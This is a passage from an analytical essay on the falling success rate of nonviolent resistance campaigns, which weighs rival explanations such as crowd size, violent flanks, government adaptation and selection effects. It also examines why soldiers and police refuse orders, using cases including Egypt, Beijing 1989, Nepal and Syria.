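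The Lab's figure has no end date, so it may include the 2020s, but a few bad years could not account for the difference. In the illustrative count, 20 of 60 campaigns succeeded in the 2010s. Lowering that success rate to 10 per cent would take another 140 campaigns since 2019, all of them failures.

The two figures also cover different movements. Chenoweth's includes every maximalist campaign, whether or not the participants wanted democracy. If democracy movements made up a third of the 60 finished campaigns and won 10 per cent of the time, the other campaigns would have won 45 per cent of the time, which is believable. If democracy movements made up two-thirds and won at the same rate, the others would have needed an implausible success rate of 80 per cent.

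The researchers probably also define success differently. Egypt's protesters removed Hosni Mubarak in 2011, which counts as a success under NAVCO's rules but would be a failure if success meant obtaining a democracy. This difference seems the most likely source of most of the gap, though only the Lab could confirm it.

The verdict on Georgia's protests depends on the question asked. In *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, Cebul (2025) lists Georgia with Ecuador, Guatemala, Slovakia and South Korea as countries where nonviolent campaigns delayed or reversed the erosion of democracy. In the Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization*, Cebul and Freddy Guevara group it with Hong Kong and Venezuela, where democracy movements have struggled. Both descriptions are defensible because Georgian protesters made their government withdraw a bill on foreign-funded organisations in 2023, but the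 government passed a similar one in 2024.

Cebul and Guevara describe a "sharp decline" in the success of democracy movements but give no percentage. Until the Lab publishes its list of cases, the figure of under 34 per cent is the better one for nonviolent campaigns in general. The 90 per cent figure may fairly describe how rarely movements have secured democracy, but it would be a mistake to treat it as an update of the same series.

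### The years since 2019

Using NAVCO 1.4, which runs to 2021, Chenoweth (2022) wrote in *Can nonviolent resistance survive COVID-19?* that maximalist nonviolent campaigns were having their lowest success rates in more than a century. The 2020 figures don't support a claim that strong, since they put the rate for the 2010s well above the 21 per cent of the late 1940s. Either very few of the campaigns that ended in 2020 and 2021 succeeded, or NAVCO 1.4 changes the results for earlier decades.

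The campaign data has probably been revised somewhat. Chenoweth's 2020 article covered 628 armed and unarmed campaigns up to 2019. The latest version of the data covers two more years but includes only 627 campaigns, according to an event page for the Ash Center's *The Breakdown with Erica Chenoweth and Steve Levitsky (Ninth Session)*. The 2020 count also drew on a second dataset, which may explain the difference.

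NAVCO has no figures for 2022 or later, so it does not cover the wave of protests led by Generation Z (people aged 13 to 28 in 2025). Chenoweth and Cebul trace the wave's inspiration to Sri Lanka in 2022 and Bangladesh in 2024, identify corruption as its main grievance, and call its results mixed. *The 2025 Surge in Global Protests Is Continuing in 2026* (Mantoiu, 2026) follows many of these movements, and other protests of the same period, into June 2026.

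Several leaders lost office. Bangladesh's prime minister fled in August 2024. Madagascar's president left in October 2025, and a colonel then seized power. Peru's president, Dina Boluarte, was removed from office the same month, but the protesters distrusted the whole political class and soon demanded that her successor resign too. Bulgaria's government collapsed after three weeks of demonstrations against corruption and the government's budget, and voters elected a new parliament in April 2026.

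Other movements won concessions or are still protesting. In Serbia, a railway station canopy collapsed in 2024 and killed more than a dozen people. Students blamed corruption, and their protests forced the prime minister out. They were still demanding elections in 2026. In Morocco, protesters demanded better hospitals and schools. The government promised more than 27,000 jobs in health and education, but it also arrested a reported 2,400 people. The protesters did not call for an end to the monarchy, so their campaign would not qualify for NAVCO.

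Elsewhere, governments used force to stay in power. Chenoweth and Cebul report that a crackdown on young protesters after Tanzania's election in late 2025 killed more than a thousand people. Iran's government responded to the protests that began in the last days of 2025 with widespread violence and internet shutdowns. In Georgia, protesters marched at Easter 2026 to mark 500 days of continuous demonstrations, which had achieved little at home.

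Even simple outcomes of recent protests can be hard to determine. Mantoiu lists Indonesia among the countries where protesters overthrew autocratic governments in 2025, but describes no change of government in the account of the protests there. US forces removed Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro from power in 2026, so his fall would not count as a success for the Venezuelans who had marched against him.

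### Nepal, September 2025

Nepal had one of the fastest uprisings of the wave. Around a fifth of its young people were unemployed, and pictures of politicians' children, nicknamed "nepo kids", with luxury gifts had caused outrage online. On 4 September 2025 the government of Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, because they had not registered with the authorities. Young organisers called for a march on 8 September in the capital, Kathmandu.

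A large crowd set out peacefully, but rioters soon took over. Protesters broke into the grounds of parliament, and police opened fire. At least 19 people died that day. The government lifted the social media ban overnight, but by then many protesters wanted the government itself to go. On 9 September crowds burned down the parliament building and the homes of prominent politicians, and dozens more people died. Oli resigned, and the army took control of the streets that evening.

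Activists then used Discord, a chat service popular with video game players, to debate who should run the country. They settled on Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who became interim prime minister on 12 September. The president dissolved parliament and called an election for March 2026. The Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded in 2022, became the largest in parliament, and Balendra Shah, a 35-year-old former mayor of Kathmandu, became the country's youngest prime minister. Mantoiu notes that 40 per cent of the party's candidates were under 40. Many successful uprisings, including Egypt's, have led to much less change.

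A coder could easily record a success, since the protests drove Oli from office within days. But it is doubtful whether a movement whose supporters burned down parliament relied mainly on nonviolent methods. If the coder decides it did not, Nepal would count as a violent campaign that succeeded. The Major Episodes of Contention project could also leave Nepal out altogether, because it includes only episodes of more than a week and the street protests lasted about two days.

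The role of the security forces is equally unclear. Police shot at protesters on the first day, but on the second neither they nor the army stopped crowds from burning the legislature building. Some may have been reluctant to fire again after so many deaths, but the crowds may also have overwhelmed them.

### Too few cases to show a recovery

The recent victories are too few to establish a new trend. If researchers eventually code ten of these movements as maximalist nonviolent campaigns and find that five succeeded, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate would run from 19 to 81 per cent, which includes the rates of both the 1990s and the 2010s. Even if the underlying chance of success were still one in three, five or more of the ten would succeed about one time in five.

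The prominence of young people also makes the comparison harder. According to Chenoweth and Cebul, nonviolent campaigns were more than twice as likely to succeed when young people made up more than half of the front-line participants as when they made up less than a tenth. If that pattern still holds, youth-led protests should do better than the average campaign even in a decade when fewer campaigns succeed, so they could win while the success rate for other campaigns fell.

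Journalists and researchers are also more likely to notice a youth uprising that topples a leader than one that fades after a fortnight, so an informal list of uprisings in the wave will include too many successful ones. According to Mantoiu, more than 70 countries had some form of unrest in 2025. Only a handful of their governments fell, although most of the protesters were not trying to bring one down.

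## Rival explanations of the fall

Researchers have blamed the falling success rate on the movements, the governments they face and changes in world politics. The rate may also have fallen because the count now includes more weak campaigns. These explanations have different implications for citizens' power. If movements have simply become worse at organising, people could regain the power they had in the 1990s by organising better. If governments have learned to defeat movements, that power has shrunk. If the added campaigns are mostly weak, the rate could fall without any government becoming harder to defeat.

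### Smaller crowds

Chenoweth's 2020 article attributes most of the fall to the movements themselves, starting with their size. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved about 2 per cent of the country's population in the 1980s and 2.7 per cent in the 1990s, but only 1.3 per cent after 2010. Participation began to fall in the 2000s, at about the same time as the success rate. Bigger crowds are harder to police, disrupt more of the economy, and are more likely to include friends and relatives of people who work for the state.

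A few enormous campaigns can raise an average like this. Holmberg, a graduate student at Uppsala University, found an even steeper fall in NAVCO 2.1, from about 580,000 participants per campaign-year in 1945–99 to about 155,000 in 2000–13. But the standard deviation in both periods was more than two and a half times the average, so a few enormous campaigns could account for much of the change. This problem affects his diversity figures less. The average campaign-year bridged 6.4 of nine social divisions, such as class, religion and region, before 2000 and 4.1 afterwards.

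Even if crowds have shrunk, this may be a result of declining success as well as a cause. People are more willing to risk arrest for a campaign they expect to win, so a decade of defeats gives them reason to stay at home.

### The 3.5 per cent rule

The best-known claim about crowd size is the "3.5% rule", which Chenoweth presented in a talk in 2013. According to the rule, no government has withstood a campaign that mobilised 3.5 per cent of the population at its peak. Robson (2019) repeated this claim to BBC readers in *The '3.5% rule'*. The figure refers to a single peak event, so turnouts on different days can't be added together. In the United States, 3.5 per cent of the population is nearly 12 million people.

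The 3.5% rule now has at least two exceptions. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, reported that Bahrain's movement of 2011–14 decisively failed even though participation peaked at over 6 per cent of the population. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* adds Brunei. Yom and Gause (2012) judged that a revolution in Bahrain nearly succeeded in March 2011, the month Saudi troops arrived to support the monarchy. Bahrain and Brunei are both very small. In a country of a million people, 35,000 marchers meet the threshold, and a larger ally can easily send enough troops to make up for any local shortage.

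Chenoweth calls the 3.5 per cent rule a tendency and warns that movements should not treat it as a recipe. A movement usually needs organisation, momentum and good leadership before it can bring out 3.5 per cent of a country's population. In a passage quoted by the Commons Library, Chenoweth describes large crowds as "the tip of the iceberg" of public support. Organisers who put all their effort into one huge march might reach 3.5 per cent without the public support that usually comes with it.

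The 3.5 per cent rule does little to explain the falling success rate, because most successful movements never reached that threshold. The average campaign in the 1990s was also below it, yet about two-thirds of campaigns in that decade won.

### Marches without strikes

Chenoweth also argues that recent movements rely too heavily on demonstrations and neglect general strikes and mass civil disobedience. A government can wait for a march to end, but a strike costs it money every day. In February 2020, Hong Kong hospital workers went on strike to demand that the city close its border with mainland China because of the coronavirus. The government closed all but three of the border checkpoints. But the strikers asked for much less than the city's democracy movement did, so their success doesn't show that strikes would have won free elections.

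This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence that tactics have changed in the way it requires. Chenoweth's article gives no figures for how often campaigns used strikes in each decade, and Holmberg could not test the idea because he lacked suitable data. Governments also influence the choice of tactics. A long strike usually needs a union or professional association to organise it, so if a government bans independent unions and jails their leaders, people may be able to arrange only a march.

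### Organising online

In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci explains how digital tools let protesters do without formal organisations. In November 2011, clashes in Cairo injured thousands of people, and volunteer doctors used Twitter to ask for supplies. Ahmed, a 22-year-old pharmacy student living in a Gulf state, noticed that nobody could tell which requests others had already met, so he started a Twitter account to coordinate the requests. Three young women joined him, and within a day the four were handling almost all the supplies for ten field hospitals. They later raised over $40,000 for surgical equipment in under five hours.

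Tufekci admires this work but thinks that such speed can leave a movement weaker than it looks. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington had spent years building a movement, and then spent six months on logistics alone, using index cards and paper files. The Women's March of January 2017 began as a Facebook group after Donald Trump's election and became the largest march in American history. *A Response to Johanne Kübler's A Review of Zeynep Tufekci* (Tufekci, 2019) compares the older kind of protest to the exclamation mark at the end of a long sentence, and the newer kind to the sentence's first letter.

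In her theory, a protest threatens a government because it shows what else the movement could do. Waging Nonviolence's *Is it now too easy to organize mass protest?* (2018) describes the three capacities she distinguishes. Narrative capacity is the ability to spread a movement's account of events, disruptive capacity is the ability to interrupt business as usual, and electoral capacity is the ability to influence elections. A crowd of 200,000 used to be good evidence that a movement had some of these capacities, because it could hardly have gathered without them. Now it may show only that a message spread quickly. A passage from the book quoted in Working Library's *Tactical freeze* adds that such movements often cannot change course after their first rapid growth, and that without leaders they cannot negotiate.

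Governments can exploit these weaknesses. According to Schneier (2017), in *Book Review*, the authorities responded to protests in Hong Kong in the mid-2010s by pulling back the police, which denied protesters the dramatic videos that would have held the world's attention. After Mubarak fell, Egypt's army set up its own Facebook page, and government agents and the mobs they stirred up were soon harassing activists on Twitter.

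Online organising can't explain the start of the decline, which Chenoweth and Shay date to 2001, three years before Facebook existed. It also fits the recent youth uprisings badly. In *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, Thaler (2026) lists Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Nepal and Madagascar among the countries where youth-led protests toppled governments, and notes that people found ways to organise with digital tools despite state surveillance. In *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, Chenoweth and Cebul acknowledge that decentralised movements mobilise faster and are harder to repress completely, though these movements struggle to restrain violence or make credible promises in negotiations.

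Weak organisation may do more damage after a ruler falls. Thaler observes that protesters often agree on what they oppose but not on what should replace it, which gives better organised groups, such as the army, a chance to take power. This fits Madagascar, where a colonel took over. Bangladesh has done better so far. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, credits the uprising there with restoring democracy through the February 2026 election, although Thaler notes that the new prime minister is an establishment politician. NAVCO's success rate measures whether rulers fall, so Tufekci's argument better explains why movements fail to secure democracy than why that rate has dropped.

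### Violent flanks

From the 1970s until 2010, between 30 and 35 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had a violent flank, but in the 2010s more than half did. Chenoweth argues that violence leads to more indiscriminate repression and makes it harder for protesters to present themselves as innocent victims. A government can also point to a few street fighters to portray a whole movement as a threat to public order.

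Even if all this is true, the increase in violent flanks is too small to explain most of the fall in success. Suppose the share of campaigns with violent flanks rose from 33 to 55 per cent, and that a flank lowers a campaign's chance of success by 30 percentage points, a very large effect. The overall success rate would then fall by about 7 points (22 per cent of 30), whereas the recorded fall since the 1990s is more than 30 points. Now suppose, as the most extreme case, that every campaign with a violent flank fails. Campaigns without one would need a success rate of 97 per cent to produce the 65 per cent recorded for the 1990s. At that same rate, about 44 per cent of all campaigns would have succeeded in the 2010s, still well above the true figure.

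Holmberg found that the share of campaign-years with nonviolent discipline rose from 79 per cent before 2000 to 86 per cent in 2000–13. This does not refute Chenoweth, because Holmberg counted a campaign with a violent flank as disciplined if it clearly rejected that flank. His data also stop in 2013 and lack this information for about a third of the later campaign-years.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Madagascar's protests began peacefully and became more chaotic after police used tear gas and rubber bullets. Governments also send infiltrators to provoke violence, so a violent flank may be a result of the state's actions. Violence does not always prevent a campaign from winning, at least in the short term. Chenoweth and Cebul accept that violent protests compelled change in Nepal and Madagascar, but doubt that such methods lead to stable democracy.

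### Governments that learned

In a 2017 paper, which Waging Nonviolence summarised, Chenoweth attributed more of the movements' failures to how governments responded. Rulers had seen unarmed crowds bring down other rulers and had developed "more politically savvy" responses. These included rewarding elites for loyalty, infiltrating and dividing the opposition, and strengthening the government's public claim to legitimacy.

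The paper's figures on violence fit this argument. Governments used lethal force against 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns after 2007, compared with 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006, yet mass killings of nonviolent protesters had become less frequent. Governments may have learned to kill enough people to frighten the rest without committing a massacre that provokes larger protests. But better reporting could explain part of the increase in recorded lethal force. A phone video can now make a single death known around the world, while researchers might never have learned of a similar death in 1955.

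In Holmberg's data, repression was followed by higher turnout in 61 per cent of campaign-years before 2000, but in only 39 per cent from 2000 to 2013. This drop would be expected if governments had become better at choosing whom to hurt and how publicly, but also if movements had become worse at turning outrage into turnout, so it can't show which side changed.

Autocracies also help one another. Chenoweth told Harvard Magazine that Russia had sent troops to Kazakhstan and that Belarus had provided security advisers to Venezuela. The Ash Center reports that 36 activists, scholars and donor representatives from 21 countries met at a 2025 summit and sorted through 126 possible sources of authoritarian resilience. They ranked alliances between autocracies among the five most urgent problems, along with disinformation, autocrats' manufactured legitimacy, divisions among democrats and movements'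 stale tactics. The participants know the problem at first hand, but their list of current problems is not evidence that autocracies cooperate more than they used to, and such help is not new, since Soviet tanks saved East Germany's government in 1953.

In a 2020 article, Chenoweth considers the related claim that movements now face more entrenched regimes, such as those in Belarus, Iran and Russia. Chenoweth objects that observers tend to judge a regime's strength by whether it survived. Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan seemed immovable until protests brought it down in 2019, and then people said it had been weak all along. This is a good objection to explaining individual cases in hindsight, but researchers could avoid the problem by measuring a government's strength before protests begin, for example by its revenue or the cohesion of its ruling party.

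A trainer of activists, commenting below Waging Nonviolence's summary, doubted that there is a lasting trend. In his view, each tactic becomes less effective as governments adapt to it, until movements invent another. The record since 1945 contains one long rise and one fall, which is too little to tell a cycle from a permanent change.

### Less pressure from abroad

A ruler who depends on foreign democracies for aid or weapons has reason to avoid massacres. Chenoweth cites the sociologist Daniel Ritter, who argued that such rulers were especially vulnerable to unarmed uprisings after the Cold War. Egypt's army, for instance, was highly sensitive to American scrutiny in 2011. Thaler dates the decline of nonviolent resistance to around 2012, and writes that the United States and other countries have become less willing or able to hold violent governments to account. The Ash Center adds that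 Western democracies are cutting their assistance to democracy movements.

Chenoweth replies that the United States was never a dependable supporter of democracy. It helped install the Shah of Iran, Mobutu in Congo and Pinochet in Chile, and it backed the government that crushed Bahrain's uprising. Democratic patrons also have less control over their allies than this explanation requires. The timing fits poorly too, because Trump's election in 2016 and the more recent aid cuts both came long after the success rate had begun to fall.

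Foreign support may explain the peak of the 1990s better than the later decline. The collapse of the Soviet Union left many rulers without a patron, and those who turned to the West for money had to look respectable. If these unusual conditions made governments easier to overthrow for a decade, some of the drop in the success rate since then is a return to normal.

### Are smaller movements a cause or a symptom?

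In 2020 Chenoweth attributed the fall more to changes in movements than to changes in their environment, for two main reasons. The historical record gave little support to the arguments about entrenched regimes and American retreat, and the outcomes of past campaigns had depended much more on mass participation and defections than on foreign governments. Chenoweth conceded that states might have become better at anticipating and suppressing protest.

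But participation is a poor basis for this ranking, because governments can affect it. Suppose an infiltrator starts a fight at a march, the police respond with clubs, and families stay away the following week. A dataset would show a smaller crowd and a violent flank, and both would look like changes in the movement. Repression can also explain the lack of leaders, since a movement without them is harder to destroy through arrests. Crowd size could therefore predict success very well even if more effective repression had caused the whole decline in the success rate.

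Holmberg's regressions, which test mobilisation, resilience and leverage in each period, can't separate these possibilities. He found that defections by security forces predicted success only before 2000, and crowd size only after. He concluded that movements had become worse at mobilising people and at using their leverage. But the model for the later period has more than a dozen variables and only 84 campaign-years. It implies that a campaign's odds of success rise more than ten thousandfold when repression backfires, a sign that it has too many variables for the data. With so small a sample, defections may still have mattered after 2000 even though their effect wasn't statistically significant.

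Chenoweth's emphasis has since shifted. By 2025, according to Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth was working on a book provisionally called "The End of People Power". The magazine reports that Chenoweth still attributes the fall partly to the overuse of street protest, but also to governments that control information, provoke violence and criminalise protest. Chenoweth considers a decline in defections, especially by security forces, more significant still. This explanation is more convincing than the 2020 ranking because it recognises that governments may cause some of the movements' weaknesses.

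### More weak campaigns

The success rate could also fall through a selection effect, in which the mix of campaigns being counted changes. When organising a protest took months, weak movements often gave up before they reached 1,000 participants. If a movement can now fill a square within days, more weak ones will be counted and then lose. Sojourners describes protests as easier to start but more difficult to resolve. Dawn's *Protest politics* (2025) reports that the Carnegie Endowment's tracker recorded more than 142 significant anti-government protests in a year, though most would not meet NAVCO's definition of a campaign.

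To see how much this could explain, suppose that the 1990s had 40 campaigns, with the average size and success rate that Chenoweth reports. Suppose also that the 96 campaigns that began in the 2010s were 40 like those and 56 small ones that usually lost. For simplicity, the example assumes that all of them have ended.

| Hypothetical campaigns of the 2010s | Number | Average peak participation | Success rate |
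|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as those of the 1990s | 40 | 2.7% | 65% |
| Additional weak campaigns | 56 | 0.3% | 11% |
| All campaigns | 96 | 1.3% | 33% |

The bottom row matches the published figures for both size and success, although no strong campaign has become smaller or less likely to win. Nobody knows whether the real campaigns divide this way. The example shows only that the two averages are not enough to distinguish the addition of many weak campaigns from a general loss of power.

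Chenoweth considered a statistical effect of this kind but set it aside because armed campaigns had also become less successful, even though there were fewer of them. This suggests another cause, but it does not rule out selection among nonviolent campaigns. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped financing many armed groups when the Cold War ended, so the two success rates could have fallen for different reasons.

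The number of victories is a better test, because additional weak campaigns should not reduce it. In the earlier illustrative counts, victories fell from 26 in the 1990s to 20 in the 2010s, but six wins among the 36 unfinished campaigns would make up the difference. On these numbers, selection could explain most of the fall in the success rate, but so could tougher governments combined with more frequent attempts to remove them.

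Selection can also affect which governments are in the count. The uprisings of 1989 and the 1990s removed many of the autocracies that were easiest to overthrow. Those that remained were harder to overthrow on average, even if none had learned new ways to defeat protests. The success rate would therefore fall even though citizens of the surviving autocracies had no less leverage than before.

### Telling selection from lost leverage

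Researchers could start to separate these possibilities by measuring the share of rulers who lose office to nonviolent campaigns each year. Adding hopeless campaigns lowers the success rate but doesn't change this share. If the share has fallen since the 1990s, and the fall remains when researchers compare similar governments, citizens have probably lost leverage. Gleditsch and colleagues' work on leaders' risk of losing office is a good model, but their data end in 2006.

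Researchers would also need to know how strong each movement was before it first met the police. They could record how many unions and associations supported it, how long its organisers had prepared and how many people came on the first day. If movements that were equally strong at the start win as often now as in the 1990s, selection is the better explanation. Coders would have to search the same kinds of sources for every decade, because better news coverage could otherwise add failed movements only to recent decades.

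Mobile internet reached different countries and regions at different times, so its spread offers another test. If selection is at work, there should be more campaigns and a lower success rate after mobile internet arrives, but about as many victories as before. Fewer victories would suggest that the technology had helped governments more than protesters.

Comparing equally strong movements, however, can miss the effect of repression that stops movements from becoming strong. A government that has broken up the unions and jailed experienced organisers will face few strong movements, but those that still appear may win as often as ever. Researchers would therefore have to count how many strong movements arise as well as how often they win.

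## What defection is and why soldiers and police refuse

Chenoweth now thinks a decline in defections explains much of the fall in the success rate. To test that claim, researchers have to decide what counts as a defection. A policeman who calls in sick on the day of a march and a general who seizes the presidential palace have both failed their ruler, but in very different ways and probably for different reasons.

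### Kinds of disloyalty

Defection, in the broad sense, is any refusal by security forces to serve the government against a campaign. The table lists its main forms and two related kinds of disloyalty, mutinies and coups, which can happen without a campaign.

| Kind | What soldiers or police do |
|---|---|
| Shirking | Stay in post but do not carry out orders to repress |
| Open criticism or support | Speak against the government, or for the campaign, while still in uniform |
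| Withdrawal of backing | Tell the ruler or the public that they will no longer defend him |
| Desertion | Leave the forces to avoid serving |
| Side-switching | Leave the government's forces to act for its opponents |
| Mutiny | Defy their superiors openly as a group, usually to press demands |
| Coup | Seize control of the government |

One episode can include several of these. In Madagascar in October 2025, an army unit called CAPSAT announced that it would refuse orders to shoot and urged other soldiers to do the same. It then escorted protesters into the capital's main square, and within days its colonel took power. A researcher could classify this as open support, mutiny, side-switching or a coup, depending on which day's events they considered.

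Researchers also define "defection" differently. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, uses it only for soldiers or police who break away from the government and actively side with the opposition. He distinguishes this from a coup because defectors need an opposition to join and can act alone, often far from the capital. Coup plotters have to coordinate at the centre of power, and they usually want to preserve the army and keep their ranks in it.

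Dworschak's statistics come from the yearly NAVCO 2.0 data, which record whether part of the security forces switched sides and openly supported the opposition. Under a strict reading, Leipzig in October 1989 would not count as a defection, because the commanders who pulled their forces back did not join the protesters. Yet Dworschak mentions East Germany as a case of large-scale defections, citing another scholar's work.

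Tófalvi (2013), in *Military Disloyalty and Regime Change*, starts with a milder form of disloyalty, noncompliance, in which soldiers refuse to carry out commands or pass them on but do nothing else to help the opposition. They can refuse privately, or publicly by assuring protesters that the army will not attack them. Tófalvi observes that private refusal harms a ruler only to the extent that he cannot replace the person who refuses.

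### One soldier, one unit or the whole army

A policeman who deliberately aims over the crowd's heads changes little if the man next to him does not. When a whole unit refuses, it leaves a gap in the cordon, and other units hear about it. The refusal that matters most may come from commanders whose troops still obey them. On 31 January 2011, Egypt's army announced that it would not use force against the protesters. Only the generals had failed to support Mubarak, and their soldiers went on obeying orders.

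It also matters whether the police or the army refuses. In most countries the police meet a crowd first. They have shields, tear gas and training to disperse people without killing many of them. Soldiers may have only rifles and armoured vehicles, so an order to clear a square is much closer to an order to kill. Many armies also dislike police work. But the police may have more to fear from a revolution than soldiers do, because people remember which officers beat them.

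In Egypt, the police fought protesters for four days before abandoning the streets on 28 January, and Mubarak sent in the army only after that. Recording defection as a single yes or no for the year leaves out this difference between the police and the army. It also leaves out that a ruler whose police can clear the streets doesn't have to find out whether his army would obey.

### Beijing, 1989

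The suppression of the Beijing protests shows that even a serious refusal can achieve little if a ruler has other units. In May 1989, while students occupied Tiananmen Square, China's leaders decided to impose martial law. Their plan relied partly on the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 150 kilometres from the capital. Its commander, Major General Xu Qinxian, received the order orally and refused to lead his troops into the city. His superiors removed him, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison.

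When the first troops tried to enter Beijing, residents surrounded their trucks, gave them food and argued with them. The columns withdrew to the outskirts after a few days. It is hard to say whether the soldiers refused to push through the crowds or were unable to without orders to shoot.

The leaders then assembled a much larger force from armies based in many parts of China. On the night of 3 June it fought its way to the square, killing at least hundreds of people. The 38th Group Army took part under other officers and did some of the worst shooting. The 28th Group Army halted among angry residents the next day, and the authorities later demoted its commander.

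Xu refused as an individual, and he told his superiors rather than the public. His unit went without him, so this was not a unit defection. The 28th's halt looks like shirking by a whole formation, although its officers could say that the crowd had blocked the road. No part of the army joined the protesters, so a dataset that counts only side-switching would miss both Xu's open refusal and the 28th's stalled advance. Counting every refusal would record a defection but would not show how completely the government got its way.

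The Chinese government needed enough obedient units, and it had many to choose from. Tófalvi's point about replacing individuals therefore applies to whole units too. A small country with one brigade near the capital would find it much harder to replace a unit that refused.

### Refusal in peaceful and armed campaigns

Writers on civil resistance have long argued that soldiers are more likely to defect when the crowd is peaceful. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the evidence for this limited and mixed, and blame measures that lump all kinds of disloyalty together. When they separated the kinds, they found that nonviolent campaigns made shirking, open criticism or support, and withdrawal of backing more likely. Large-scale shifts in loyalty were also more likely during nonviolent campaigns, but desertion and side-switching were more likely during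 violent ones.

They explain the pattern by the burdens each kind of campaign places on soldiers, including those of repressing people, fighting and getting out. An unarmed crowd puts a soldier in little danger, so he has no urgent reason to run. If he does not want to hurt people, he can stay and do less than his orders require. Armed rebels may kill him if he stays, and they may also hold territory he can escape to and have an organisation that will take him in, with his weapon.

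Switching sides to join the protesters, the familiar image of defection, is more typical of armed revolts than of peaceful ones. A study that counts only side-switching therefore leaves out the forms of refusal that peaceful protest seems to encourage most. It could find that nonviolence has no effect on soldiers even if thousands of them had stopped carrying out orders.

This comparison, like the one of success rates, depends on which movements choose nonviolence. People may be more likely to march unarmed when they expect sympathy from the army than when they expect a massacre. Some of the extra shirking could therefore be due to the kind of army that peaceful movements tend to face, rather than their nonviolence.

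Two newer datasets should help. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset on disloyalty during both types of campaign. *Introducing the Military Mutinies and Defections Database (MMDD), 1945–2017* (Johnson, 2021) records and maps acts of military indiscipline worldwide. More than a third of the mutinies it records were violent, and 6 per cent were associated with civilian deaths. Mutinies were more likely in anocracies, which mix democratic and autocratic features, than in full democracies or autocracies.

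Mutineers often want higher pay or better conditions and do not oppose the president, so the number of mutinies is a poor measure of how often soldiers refuse to act against protesters. Neither dataset covers the years after 2017, so they cannot show whether refusal has become rarer in the most recent protests. Both also depend on what outsiders can see. Large-scale desertion is hard to hide, but an officer who shirks has good reason to make an excuse, such as a failed radio, and a government that suspects him may keep quiet about it.

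### What a soldier weighs

Tófalvi distinguishes vertical loyalty, which runs up the chain of command, from horizontal loyalty among soldiers, and argues that armies become unreliable when soldiers put horizontal loyalty first. Soldiers from a disadvantaged ethnic group, for example, may feel closer to one another and to protesters from that group than to their commanders. Conscripts may know people in the crowd they are ordered to fire on, and after serving briefly they go home to live among them. Volunteers depend on the army for their livelihood and career, so Tófalvi expects them to be more loyal.

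Even a soldier with no friends in the crowd may find it hard to shoot people who pose no threat to him. Many Syrian soldiers who fled in 2011 told interviewers they left because they would not fire on civilians. Such testimony deserves some caution, because interviewers seldom reach the men who stayed and fired, and a deserter living among the government's opponents has reasons to give a moral motive rather than admit to fear.

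Governments try to weaken soldiers' and police officers' moral objections to repression by describing protesters as dangerous. In January 2026, Iran's state media began calling demonstrators "terrorists" to encourage security commanders (The Soufan Center, 2026). Soldiers find such descriptions easier to believe when some protesters are violent.

The soldier also has to think about punishment. He may go to prison or face execution if he refuses and the government survives, but its successors may put him on trial if he shoots and it falls. Xu Qinxian seems to have had this in mind. In a video of his court martial made public in 2025, he said that a commander who carried out such a mission badly could go down in history as a criminal.

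Fear of a later trial can also keep soldiers loyal. Soldiers who have already killed protesters have less to gain from changing sides because they are unlikely to be pardoned. An opinion article published by Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based abroad and critical of the Iranian government, called this "forced loyalty". If this is right, soldiers are most likely to refuse orders before the first serious bloodshed. Opposition leaders who promise an amnesty are trying to give soldiers a reason to defect even after that point.

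*Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (Nepstad, 2013) identifies ten influences on military defection and picks out two as especially important: whether soldiers receive economic or political benefits from the regime, and whether they think the regime is fragile, judging by how other countries respond to the conflict.

Tunisia shows how such benefits can matter. According to Dworschak, President Habib Bourguiba funded his army well and let its brigades train together. The army resented having to suppress unrest in 1978 and 1984 but obeyed. His successor, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept the army small and underfunded. In 2011, the first units to defect lacked both the training and the equipment to face large protests, and others soon joined them or did nothing. The 2011 protests were also larger and differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

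Generals may also want to protect the army's budget, its businesses or its reputation, and above all its unity. Dworschak cites research suggesting that commanders avoid giving orders that might split their troops. A general who doubts that his men would shoot can protect his authority by not ordering them to. His decision may be a response to what he expects from the ranks, even if it looks from outside like one made at the top.

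### Guessing what others will do

Each of these motives depends partly on what other soldiers decide. A soldier who refuses alone is easy to punish, but he will probably escape punishment if half the army refuses with him. Hume's argument about subjects therefore applies to soldiers too. A soldier who believes that most of his comrades will obey has reason to obey as well, even if they all privately wish to refuse.

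When people join the side they expect to win, political scientists call it bandwagoning. A few visible refusals persuade others that the ruler will fall, and when they refuse too, they help bring him down. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* describes this as a potentially self-fulfilling prophecy and adds that soldiers may misread the signs. If police drive a peaceful crowd off the streets, soldiers may conclude that the movement has lost, although such attacks sometimes bring out a bigger crowd the next day.

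Nepstad's finding about foreign reactions is also consistent with this. Officers all hear at once that their government has lost a powerful ally's military backing, as East Germany's had by 1989, and each knows that the others have heard it.

Such guesses also explain why defection is so hard to predict. The same army, with the same pay and ties to the public, might hold together or break up depending on a rumour or on who refuses first. Researchers can say which armies are more at risk of defection, but they will probably never be able to predict when it will happen.

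### Recruiting people who will not refuse

Rulers understand these motives and organise their forces with them in mind. Coup-proofing means arranging the security forces so that they cannot or will not turn on the ruler. Rulers often do it mainly to guard against ambitious officers, but many of the same measures affect how soldiers respond to a crowd.

Some governments try to prevent defection by recruiting soldiers and police who have few ties to likely protesters. Chenoweth and Stephan call this separation social distance. In Syria, the Assad family filled many senior posts with Alawites, members of its own religious minority, while most conscripts were Sunni, like most of the population. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted after 2011, largely Sunnis from the lower ranks. The best-equipped units and most of the high command stayed.

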